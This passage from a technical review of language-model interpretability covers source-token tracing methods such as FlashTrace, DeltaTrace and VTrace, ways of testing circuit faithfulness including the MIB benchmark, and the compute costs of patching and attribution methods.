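FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, traces a whole span at once. It uses the proximity formula from information flow routes, which scores a vector by how close it is to the sum it helped to form. If *vⱼ* is the vector a head copies from position *j*, and *aᵢⱼ* is the attention weight from position *i*, then the head's total contribution from *j* to a span *S* is

Σ*ᵢ* *aᵢⱼ* · *vⱼ* = *vⱼ* · Σ*ᵢ* *aᵢⱼ*, over all *i* in *S*

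Three answer tokens that attend to "12" with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 together receive 0.8 times the same vector. FlashTrace therefore computes that vector once, however long the span is, and compares it with the sum of the span's own vectors. This took under 20 seconds for a span of 5,000 tokens, while running flow routes token by token took 38 minutes. But opposite contributions to two tokens in the span cancel before the comparison. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this but did not see it harm their results.

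FlashTrace then adds up each position's scores over all heads and layers. Unlike ALTI-Logit, it does not track how information from different words mixes from layer to layer, so a position gets credit for whatever its vector held at each layer, including information from other words. Its scores, like those from flow routes, don't show whether a word favoured the answer or counted against it.

To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace makes the reasoning tokens the next target, each weighted by the score it has just received. Let *w*₀ be the scores that prompt tokens receive directly, *w*₁ their scores after one such hop, and so on. If ρ₀ is the share that reasoning tokens absorbed in the initial trace and ρ₁ the share they absorbed in the next, then

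final score = *w*₀ + ρ₀ · *w*₁ + ρ₀ρ₁ · *w*₂ + …

Suppose the initial trace assigns 10% to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the next trace assigns 40% of the reasoning's share to the prompt. The prompt then has 10% + 0.4 · 90% = 46%. The other 54% is still in the reasoning, and FlashTrace drops that share if it stops after one hop, as it did in the main experiments.

Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace mainly on Qwen3-8B, usually with 100 correctly answered questions per task. On chains of six variable assignments, it placed 66% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of its ranking of the prompt, against 20% for flow routes. They also masked prompt tokens in order of rank and measured how much of the response's probability remained on average. This average, the deletion score, is lower when the important tokens come early in the ranking. On MoreHopQA, where questions take three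 or more steps, FlashTrace scored 0.128 and flow routes 0.146. FlashTrace also beat flow routes on Llama 3.1 8B.

These results don't establish that the recursion is responsible. Pan and colleagues write that a single hop significantly improves faithfulness, but their comparison on MoreHopQA gives deletion scores of 0.127 with no hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. A stricter score that also considers the size of the attributions was 0.209 with no hops, 0.205 with one and 0.209 with three. One reason may be that the deletion test depends only on the order of the prompt tokens, and reasoning tokens can receive nearly all the credit without changing that order. A hop would matter more where it brings up words that the direct trace missed, as with "3" and "4" above, but they compared hop counts only on MoreHopQA.

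FlashTrace works best when a few words contain the evidence. When many words each contribute a little, it gives each a small score and may rank none of them highly, and it sometimes overrates punctuation and formatting. Pan and colleagues advise treating the scores in such cases as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

### DeltaTrace

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids hops by tracing the total log probability of the whole response, including the reasoning. It runs the model twice on the same stored response, once with the original prompt and once with the prompt tokens under study replaced by an end-of-sequence token. It adds up the log probabilities of all the response tokens in each run, then divides the difference between the two totals among the replaced tokens. Because each total includes the log probability of "12", the prompt words that made "12" likely get credit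 for it directly.

The backward pass resembles ordinary backpropagation, but in place of each function's gradient it uses the slope of the straight line between the function's values in the two runs:

secant slope = (output in original run − output in masked run) / (input in original run − input in masked run)

In the four-part network, B rises from 0 to 2 between the contrast run and the clean run, and the backup C falls from 1.5 to 0. The secant slope of C is therefore −0.75, whereas its gradient in the clean run is 0. B also adds to the score directly with a slope of 1, so its overall slope is 0.25. Multiplying this by B's change of 2 gives an effect of 0.5, the same as with activation patching. The trace can detect the backup because C was active in one of the two runs.

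When both factors of a product change, DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each by the average of the other's old and new values. If the first factor goes from 1 to 3 and the second from 2 to 4, their product rises from 2 to 12. The first factor gets 2 · 3 = 6 and the second gets 2 · 2 = 4, which add up to the rise of 10. In attention, the factors are the attention weights and the values, so DeltaTrace freezes neither and credits the weights for how they changed. Similar rules cover the softmax and normalisation. In the earlier saturation example, where the gradient predicted almost no fall in an attention weight, the secant slope gives the true fall of 0.88 by construction.

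Each rule divides a change in an operation's output exactly among the changes in its inputs, so repeating the division back to the embeddings conserves the total. Each token's score is the change in its embedding multiplied by the slopes carried back to it. A negative score means the token made the response less likely.

Even when the difference is conserved, a token's share of it is not the same as the effect of masking that token alone. If two sentences in the prompt state the same fact and either is enough, masking one changes little. DeltaTrace masks both together and divides the resulting difference between them, which is arguably more useful to someone looking for evidence.

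A more serious limitation is that DeltaTrace keeps the response fixed, much as other traces freeze attention weights. If a user changed "3" boxes to "5", the model would presumably write "20" and answer "18", but DeltaTrace keeps "12 − 2 = 10" in both runs. If we trace only the final answer, masking "3" will hardly lower the answer's probability, because the working still contains the result. Tracing the whole response restores the credit for "3", but a word that shaped the wording of a long derivation can then outrank one that decided the answer.

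Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released. On Qwen3-8B, it had the lowest deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks (lower is better). On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349. DeltaTrace did worse than FlashTrace on all three tasks that ask for several separate items, and the gap was largest on the task that asks for eight (0.429 against 0.352). But DeltaTrace also found more of the relevant text on that task, 14% against 8%, so which method did better depends on the measure. The deletion test masks words with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses in its second run, which probably favours DeltaTrace.

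The comparison was repeated on Qwen3.5-9B, where some layers replace ordinary attention with a memory that the model updates at every token. DeltaTrace has secant rules for these updates too. It had a lower deletion score than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks.

The new tests also cast doubt on part of FlashTrace's advantage over flow routes. On one variable-tracking task, Pan and colleagues had reported that flow routes found 14% of the relevant tokens and FlashTrace 70%. Liang and colleagues again selected the top tenth, but ranked only the words of the passage, excluding the rest of the prompt. Flow routes then found 81%, FlashTrace 72% even with three hops, and DeltaTrace 94%. Flow routes may have scored poorly in the earlier test because they gave much of their credit to the question, rather than because they failed to trace through the reasoning.

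### Reasoning about images

Models that reason about pictures receive an image as a series of patches, each taking up a position like a word. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Evidence* that existing methods rank words far above patches and miss evidence that reaches the answer by many weak paths. In one example, a police officer's cap affected the answer through reasoning tokens such as "wearing" and "badge". A direct trace ranked the cap 164th of 176 patches, following only the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all the paths ranked it 2nd.

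VTrace compares what one position supplies through attention with the update at another, and scores every pair of positions by how well the two match. It first subtracts the average over all patches from each patch, and the average over all prompt words from each word, to isolate what is specific to each. It then divides all the scores by the largest one and sums over all paths, using the formula that Ameisen and colleagues used for influence in attribution graphs. VTrace's scores don't have to add up to 1 at each node, as the shares in those graphs do, so its sums can grow with the length of the reasoning. The sums can therefore rank positions, but they don't measure how much of the answer came from each one.

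To put image patches and words on one scale, VTrace measures how far the response's log probability falls when it masks the image, the text, or both. Suppose the falls are 6, 10 and 12. Masking the image lowers the log probability by 6 when the text is present and by 12 − 10 = 2 when the text is masked, so the image gets the average, 4. The same calculation gives 8 for the text. VTrace then rescales the patch scores so that they make up 4/12, or a third, of the total.

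When VTrace ranked patches and words together, its deletion scores were on average 18% lower than those of the strongest existing methods, using Qwen3-VL-8B on six sets of visual questions. Following indirect paths made a large difference, unlike in FlashTrace. Without them, VTrace's deletion score rose from 0.187 to 0.273. Flow routes, which don't add up paths through the reasoning, averaged about 0.25 on the same benchmarks, so following indirect paths may partly make up for VTrace's weak direct scores.

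*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) replaces the trace with a predictor trained to estimate, from attention features, how much each image region affects the output. This lets a user see the attribution while the model is still writing.

### Source tokens instead of components

FlashTrace, DeltaTrace and VTrace identify the words or patches a response depended on, but not the heads, neurons or features that used them. The tokens "3" and "4" could score highly whether the model multiplies, has memorised that 3 × 4 is 12, or adds 4 three times. Someone who wants to correct a mistake can use these methods to learn which words to change in the prompt, but not which part of the model to steer.

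FlashTrace and VTrace calculate what each head copied, but then sum over heads and layers, so the totals don't show how much each one contributed. DeltaTrace's backward pass produces a slope for every activation. Multiplying each slope by the change in that activation would score components as well as tokens, but Liang and colleagues report only token scores.

Pan and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of explanation by using token scores to find the parts of the input that matter, then analysing the features there. Some selection like this seems necessary because an attribution graph usually explains one predicted token, so a 1,000-token response would need 1,000 graphs.

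## How faithfulness is tested, and how the methods score

A trace attributes an answer to particular tokens, heads or neurons, but it can be wrong about how the model produced that answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model does, but they use the word for three different claims. A circuit is faithful if its components still produce the behaviour after researchers ablate the rest of the model. A list of scores is faithful if each score predicts the effect of changing that component. A written account, such as "these neurons look up the capital of a state", is faithful if the model really works that way.

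An explanation can be faithful in one of these senses and not in another. Activation patching directly measures the effect of changing one component, so it predicts that effect perfectly, but the components with the largest effects don't necessarily form a faithful circuit. Similarly, the correlations with ablation effects reported for attribution graphs and target propagation are evidence about the faithfulness of the scores, not of circuits or labels.

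### Faithfulness and completeness of a circuit

Arora and colleagues test circuits with two formulas. If *m* is the score, such as a logit difference averaged over many prompts, then

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(∅))

completeness = (*m*(rest) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(∅))

Here *m*(circuit) is the score after ablating everything outside the circuit, *m*(rest) is the score after ablating the circuit, *m*(∅) is the score after ablating everything, and *m*(model) is the score of the intact model. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so low completeness is good, despite the name.

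Suppose the circuit is A and B in the four-part network. Under zero ablation, C and D write nothing, so the circuit scores 2. The full model scores 3 and the empty circuit scores 0, so faithfulness is 2/3, or 67%. If C and D instead take their values from the contrast run, the circuit scores 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5 and the empty circuit scores 2.5. Faithfulness is then (4.5 − 2.5) / (3 − 2.5), or 400%.

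The score is 67% rather than 100% because zero ablation removes D's constant point. With contrast values, D's point is in all three scores and cancels out, but C inflates the result in two ways. First, the test holds C at 1.5 even though B is at 2, which would normally switch C off, so the circuit's score includes both B's points and C's backup points. Second, C compensated for most of the loss in the contrast run, so the denominator is only 0.5.

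Adding either of the other parts to the circuit repairs one of the two figures:

| Circuit | Faithfulness, zero | Completeness, zero | Faithfulness, contrast | Completeness, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 67% | 83% | 400% | 0% |
| A, B, C | 67% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| A, B, D | 100% | 50% | 400% | 0% |

The best three-part circuit includes D under zero ablation and C when ablated parts are set to contrast values. Measuring completeness gives some information about the backup, C. The circuit of A, B and D is perfectly faithful under zero ablation, but ablating it leaves half of the score because C switches on when B falls to zero.

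### What the 87% depends on

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit of 26 heads keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the indirect-object task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit again with small changes to the experiment. They list six choices in designing such a test, including what to ablate, what to replace it with, and which token positions to ablate. No two of the seven earlier studies they examined made the same choices.

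Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the faithfulness percentage rose substantially. When they also kept to the circuit's token positions, the median was well over 100%. They find this worrying because that test is the closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Using outputs from a single contrast prompt instead of average outputs lowered the percentage, as did ignoring token positions. Some combinations of these choices gave results above 100% or below 0%, which might have led Wang and colleagues to choose a different circuit.

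Some choices that seem to have little to do with the circuit also affected the percentage. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages, and it was higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first. It also depends on whether averaging comes before or after taking the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit gives 2 on both. Averaging first, as in the original calculation, gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

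The original calculation also divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting a fully ablated baseline. With contrast values, the circuit of A and B would then score 150% instead of 400%.

The spread across prompts may be the more serious problem. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. An average near 100% can therefore include some prompts on which the circuit scores far above 100% and others on which it scores far below it. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

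To find out whether the right circuit itself depends on the ablation, they tested networks whose workings are known in advance. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such transformer computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses its connection to the input only to get each token's position, which is the same on every prompt. Replacing the signal on that connection with the signal from another prompt changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Like part D, the connection therefore belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation.

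Earlier researchers included the connection in the correct circuit, then tested search methods that used values from other prompts, so the methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that nobody can define the best circuit for a set of prompts without also specifying the ablation. This seems right, but the choice of ablation isn't arbitrary. It depends on whether someone wants to include the parts that cause the model to produce a name at all, which calls for zero ablation, or only the parts that determine which name it produces, which calls for mean ablation. With either ablation, a faithfulness far above 100% suggests that something outside the circuit normally lowers the score.

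### Overlap with a known circuit

Overlap with a circuit that people have already found by hand can be a misleading test of a new circuit's faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 small with edge attribution patching (EAP) and its integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG. Both methods found circuits whose components overlapped heavily with those of reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful on several tasks.

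Overlap counts every shared component equally, but a circuit can fail because one link is missing. If the reference circuit in the four-part network is A, B and C, the circuits {A, B} and {B, C} each contain two of its three parts. When the parts outside the circuit are set to their contrast values, {A, B} has a faithfulness of 400%. {B, C} has a faithfulness of 0%, because B receives nothing from A and so writes what it wrote in the contrast run.

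Hanna and colleagues assembled each circuit with a greedy search because this gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring connections from the whole model. They then removed any component left without an incoming or outgoing connection. Circuits based on exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than those from either gradient method.

### A common benchmark

The experiments above used different tasks and rules. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests every method with the same prompts, contrast prompts and scoring. Its tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. Its models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. A private set of test prompts makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark.

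A single circuit would be a poor basis for comparison, since a larger circuit is usually more faithful. *MIB* therefore asks each method for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion *k* of the connections, the two metrics are

CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

with *k* running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits produce a strong preference for the right answer, even one stronger than the model's own. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is zero when every circuit matches the model exactly. If faithfulness were 0.5 for the smaller half of the sizes and 1.5 for the larger half, CPR would be a respectable 1, but CMD would be 0.5. CMD is the better measure for anyone who wants to explain what the model does, including what works against the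 right answer.

All the tests replace everything outside the circuit with values from a contrast prompt. The benchmark also includes a model trained to perform the indirect-object task with a known circuit. For that model, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | Llama 3.1 8B, average of five tasks | Known circuit |
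|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP, contrast values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| RelP | – | – | 0.08 | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

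The first three columns of numbers show CMD, where lower is better; in the last column, higher is better. *MIB* reports that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average over both metrics. Methods that score whole components do badly partly because including one attention head adds as much to the benchmark's measure of size as including all its outgoing connections.

The most surprising result is that exact patching did far worse on Qwen 2.5 than EAP and EAP-IG, which only estimate it, though it came out best on GPT-2 small. *MIB* suggests two reasons. Patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer prompts, and effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together. Another method in the benchmark learns which connections to keep by ablating many at once. It did much better on Qwen 2.5, with a CMD of 0.03, but it wasn't the best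 method overall, so interactions between connections are probably not the whole explanation.

The two rows for EAP differ only in the replacement values used to find the circuits. On GPT-2 small, switching from average values to contrast values, which the test also uses, reduced the distance from 0.29 to 0.03. A method can therefore score much better when it uses the same kind of replacement values as the test.

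Arora and colleagues added RelP to the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. They describe it as the best attribution method on the benchmark, but its average of 0.08 ties with ordinary EAP, so neither method has a clear advantage at this level of detail. They also reported only the best of their RelP variants.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports newer entries from a competition. One team noticed that a connection can help the right answer on some prompts and hurt it on others. They recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the prompts and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. This and a better way of selecting the remaining connections gave some of the lowest distances, such as 0.01 on indirect objects in Qwen 2.5. But on the colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

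Another team got the highest CPR on indirect objects in GPT-2 small (2.43) and Qwen 2.5 (1.88) by averaging the scores of several methods. A third team scored whole paths from the input to the answer. Their distance was worse in Qwen 2.5 (0.57) than in GPT-2 small (0.02), so success on GPT-2 small is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric.

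### Choosing neurons for subject-verb agreement

The benchmark's circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers. Arora and colleagues ran a finer test on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing how well RelP and integrated gradients choose single MLP neurons. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should prefer "have" to "has". The contrast prompt switches the subject between singular and plural. They scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence types, kept the highest-scoring ones, and tested the result on 40 new pairs with mean ablation.

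With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, even with ten backward passes to RelP's one. The RelP result means that hardly any other MLP neurons need to respond to the particular sentence. It doesn't show that 200 neurons can do the whole task, because the ablation applied only to MLP neurons and left the attention heads running.

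They repeated the comparison without contrast prompts, multiplying each neuron's own activation by its RelP coefficient. This is closer to a pure backward trace. RelP again found smaller faithful circuits than integrated gradients, under both mean and zero ablation. This is the best evidence so far that a trace's scores can select the right neurons without a second prompt for comparison.

Arora and colleagues also tested the connections between neurons. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept only the strongest connections among them. RelP reached over 80% faithfulness with about 10% of the candidate connections, and did better than integrated gradients. The proportion is uncertain because they also report about 100,000 connections out of a possible 500,000, which would be 20%. A graph with 100,000 connections is far too large to read, so people study heavily pruned graphs, and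 these results give little indication of how faithful those graphs are.

### Circuits that matter for every task

A circuit can also be faithful without revealing anything particular about its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this in May 2026 on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using both EAP-IG and RelP. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the highest-scoring 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits. They did the same with single neurons.

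The study measured consistency as the share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. It measured specificity as the fall in accuracy from setting a task's own circuit to zero, minus the average fall from doing the same to each of the other five tasks' circuits.

| | Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
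| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were nearly the same from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were heads, one of which attended mostly to the start-of-text token. Such components may be necessary for almost anything the model does.

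Neurons gave the opposite result. A prompt's circuit contained roughly 30,000 neurons, and only about 1,000 of them recurred across the task's prompts. Ablating those 1,000 hurt performance on their own task much more than ablating another task's neurons did, except on the indirect-object task, where ablating its neurons left accuracy unchanged. Learned features, which the researchers tested only in Gemma 2 2B, gave results much like those for neurons.

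Sentences built from the same template, like those used to find the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, probably use the same neurons far more often than varied questions do. Finding a small circuit for a narrow task therefore doesn't mean that a broad task has one too.

The study also compared the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task. It used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. The index was 0.23 for heads and MLP layers and 0.16 for neurons. Two circuits of 100 components each would share about 37 at an index of 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks were more alike, with an index of 0.56, than the circuits the two methods found for one task.

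On the benchmark, however, EAP-IG and RelP have almost equal scores on Llama 3.1 8B. The models and selection rules differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that several quite different circuits can pass the same faithfulness test. If so, a good score shows that a circuit is sufficient, but not that it is the only candidate.

### Whether the model works as described

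*MIB* has a separate set of tests for the description that people attach to a circuit, which none of the tests above examines. A researcher writes down a simple procedure that the model might follow, with named intermediate values, and says where the model stores each one. The test then changes one value in both the procedure and the model and checks whether the two give the same answer.

For example, someone might claim that a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. There is nothing to carry in 30 + 47, so if we follow this procedure on 17 + 25 but use the carried digit from 30 + 47, we get 32 instead of 42. If the claim is right, the model should also answer 32 when we copy the part of a hidden vector that supposedly holds the carried digit from its run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. This differs from ordinary patching because the model has to give the particular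 wrong answer that the claim predicts, and a fall in the logit of the right answer isn't enough.

Distributed alignment search, the best of the original methods, learns which directions in a hidden vector to copy. At the best layer, the model and the carrying procedure agreed in 65% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and only 35% for Gemma 2 2B. The search may have failed to find the carried digit, or the models may not add by carrying. The second explanation is plausible because the attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum.

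A procedure for multiple-choice questions did better. It finds the position of the right option and then reads off that option's letter. Suppose the right option is the fourth of A, B, C and D in one prompt, and the second of P, Q, R and S in another. Copying the position from the second prompt into the first should produce "B", while copying the letter should produce "Q". In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the position had the predicted effect in 91% of cases at the best layer. This is good evidence that the model represents the position separately from the letter, though the procedure leaves out how the model finds the right option.

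In these tests, researchers located the position less well when they chose among the learned features of sparse autoencoders (65%) than when they chose among the plain entries of the hidden vector (73%). A feature with a convincing label is therefore not always a good way to find the value the model uses.

The test has a loophole because the search trains on examples of the change it is supposed to produce. In the 2025 competition, a team added nonlinear functions to the search and raised the figure for the position to 94%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough search can find a value that isn't in the model, and they ask for further checks.

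### What the tests favour

The benchmark tests circuits by ablation, so it favours methods designed to predict ablation. This can decide a comparison, as it does in the four-part network. A backward trace of the clean run credits A, B and D, while attribution patching with contrast values scores A, B and C highest. As the earlier table shows, the trace's circuit is perfect under zero ablation but scores 400% with contrast values, and the circuit from attribution patching is perfect with contrast values but scores 67% under zero ablation.

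Working backwards does not explain the difference between the methods, because attribution patching with zero as the replacement value would also choose D over C. RelP's results support this reading, since it combines the rules of a backward trace with a contrast run and does as well as EAP on the benchmark. Information flow routes use neither a contrast prompt nor the answer, and they did worse than a random ranking in three of the benchmark's eleven combinations of model and task. The missing information is probably at least part of the reason, since components that do the same thing on both prompts take up space in the circuit without improving its score.

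Neither the benchmark nor the competition includes direct logit attribution. In the four-part network, it would choose B and D, which have a faithfulness of 0% with contrast values because A is missing. That score is fair for B and D as a circuit, but it doesn't show that direct attribution mismeasures what each part wrote.

Several pairs of methods also lack a comparison on equal terms:

- Attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders, and graphs of neurons chosen by RelP.
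- Layer-wise target propagation and AttnLRP.
- Information flow routes and RelP, with neither method using a contrast prompt.
- Methods that score source tokens, such as FlashTrace and DeltaTrace, and methods that score components. The usual tests mask words for the former and ablate components for the latter.

The model with a known circuit allows a test without ablation, since the test requires only a ranking of connections. Information flow routes and EAP-IG with blended inputs both scored 0.71 on it, although they are far apart on tests that ablate the model. Exact patching scored 0.28, below a random ranking. This evidence is limited because it comes from one task in one specially trained model, and the Tracr example suggests that even a known circuit may be correct only for a particular kind of ablation.

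## What each method costs

The resources a method needs can limit how well anyone can test it. In the benchmark above, exact patching ran on fewer prompts than its approximations because it was slow, which may be one reason for its poor result on Qwen 2.5. Besides the time spent running the model, some methods need a lot of memory, training beforehand, or hours of human work.

### Forward and backward passes

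A forward pass runs the model once on a prompt. A backward pass computes how one number, such as the logit difference, changes with each activation in the model. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as four forward passes, however many components it scores.

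The table counts the passes for one prompt, or for one pair if the method compares two.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Training beforehand | Contrast prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 1 | 0 | none | no |
| Activation patching | 2, plus 1 per component | 0 | none | usually |
| Path patching | 2 per connection | 0 | none | usually |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | none | usually |
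| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | about 12 | 10 | none | usually |
| Information flow routes | 1 | 0 | none | no |
| RelP | 2, or 1 without a contrast prompt | 1 | none | optional |
| Attribution graph with transcoders | 1 | 1 per target node | a transcoder | no |

The figure for path patching comes from *Query Circuits* (2025). The ten steps for integrated gradients come from Arora and colleagues' comparison of that method with RelP. Each step changes the activations, so each backward pass needs its own forward pass. A backward pass also takes more memory than a forward pass, because the computer has to keep the activations until the gradient calculation uses them.

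The fixes in AtP\* require more compute than attribution patching alone. According to Kramár and colleagues, the query-key fix adds less than two forward passes' worth of compute, while GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer. In a 32-layer model, this raises the total from the equivalent of four forward passes to about 70, although reusing intermediate results can nearly halve the compute GradDrop needs.

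### Llama 3.1 8B on a 20-token prompt

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons. Patching each head at the last position takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 forward passes. Patching each neuron at each position of a 20-token prompt takes 32 × 14,336 × 20 = 9,175,040 passes. Attribution patching estimates all these effects with about as much compute as four forward passes.

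*Circuit-Diff* (2026), which traces edited facts through attribution graphs, reports 154,345 measurements in its main patching experiment. They took 10.3 hours on one GPU, or 0.24 seconds each. At that speed, patching the 1,024 heads one at a time would take four minutes, and patching the 9.2 million neurons would take 25 days.

Running many patches at once could make this much faster. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 9.2 million passes through an 8-billion-parameter model take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100, a GPU common in data centres, could do this in under two hours at half its peak speed. Patching every neuron on one short prompt is therefore possible, though it takes a lot of computation. The computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, because a longer prompt has more positions to patch and each pass takes longer.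 A 1,000-token prompt is 50 times as long and would need about 2,500 times as much computation. Averaging over many pairs of prompts multiplies the total by the number of pairs.

Nanda estimates that attribution patching is 30,000 times faster than activation patching for the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, but calls such comparisons somewhat unfair. Researchers could reduce the number of patching passes by first patching each head at all positions together, then testing separate positions only for the heads that matter. In Llama, this would take 1,024 passes for the first stage and 20 more for each important head. With 30 important heads, the total is 1,624 passes, compared with 20,480 for patching every head at each position separately. This shortcut can miss a head whose effects at different positions cancel out.

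Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to estimate all the effects and then confirm the largest ones by patching. If a method ranked the components perfectly, confirming the top 100 would take only 100 passes. By this measure, AtP\* often looked worse than the version without GradDrop, because GradDrop's extra backward passes help only when they reveal a component that the other version missed. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts and, for many pairs, only the query-key fix for attention and ordinary attribution patching for neurons. They suggest real patching for whole layers, since there are few of them and a gradient may approximate such a large change badly.

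### Measured running times

The best-known automated form of patching is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, using path patching to test each connection. If patching a connection changes the score by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes it. Otherwise, ACDC keeps it and tests the connections that feed it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small.

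Ferrando and Voita claim that information flow routes are about 100 times faster than ACDC, based on times of 5 seconds and 8 minutes for a batch of 50 indirect-object prompts. They took the 8 minutes from the ACDC paper and did not run both methods themselves, so differences in hardware may account for some of the gap. The two methods also compute different things, so flow routes are not a faster way to get ACDC's result. ACDC looks for connections that make the model prefer "Mary" to "John", whereas flow routes show what went into the final vector, whichever name it favours.

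*Query Circuits* makes a fairer comparison because it times ACDC against methods that estimate the same patching effects. On one indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 Large, ACDC took about five hours, while edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG each took less than 10 seconds. GPT-2 Large has 720 attention heads, five times as many as GPT-2 Small, and the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of heads.

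Attribution patching remains fast on somewhat larger models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports 0.4 seconds per prompt for all the components of GPT-2 small and 3.1 seconds for Pythia-2.8B, on one GPU. Adding the paper's second-order correction raised the Pythia-2.8B time to 8.9 seconds.

### Counting the edges

Scoring components takes much less compute than finding the connections between them. If every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B can affect every neuron in a later layer at the same or a later position, a 20-token prompt has about 21 trillion possible edges between neurons, which is too many to test individually by path patching.

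A backward pass from one target gives the strength of every edge into it, so tracing needs only one pass per target, however many edges there are. Arora and colleagues' test had 500,000 possible edges among the top 1,000 neurons. Path patching would need up to a million forward passes to measure them, while tracing needs about 1,000 backward passes. They note that their program runs these backward passes one after another, which leaves much of the hardware's capacity unused.

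With transcoders, the targets are the active features. Ameisen and colleagues found that the compute needed to generate a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features, and that the backward passes use most of it. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt would have 4,700 active features and need about as many backward passes. Because generating graphs took a lot of compute, Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their method on only 260 prompts.

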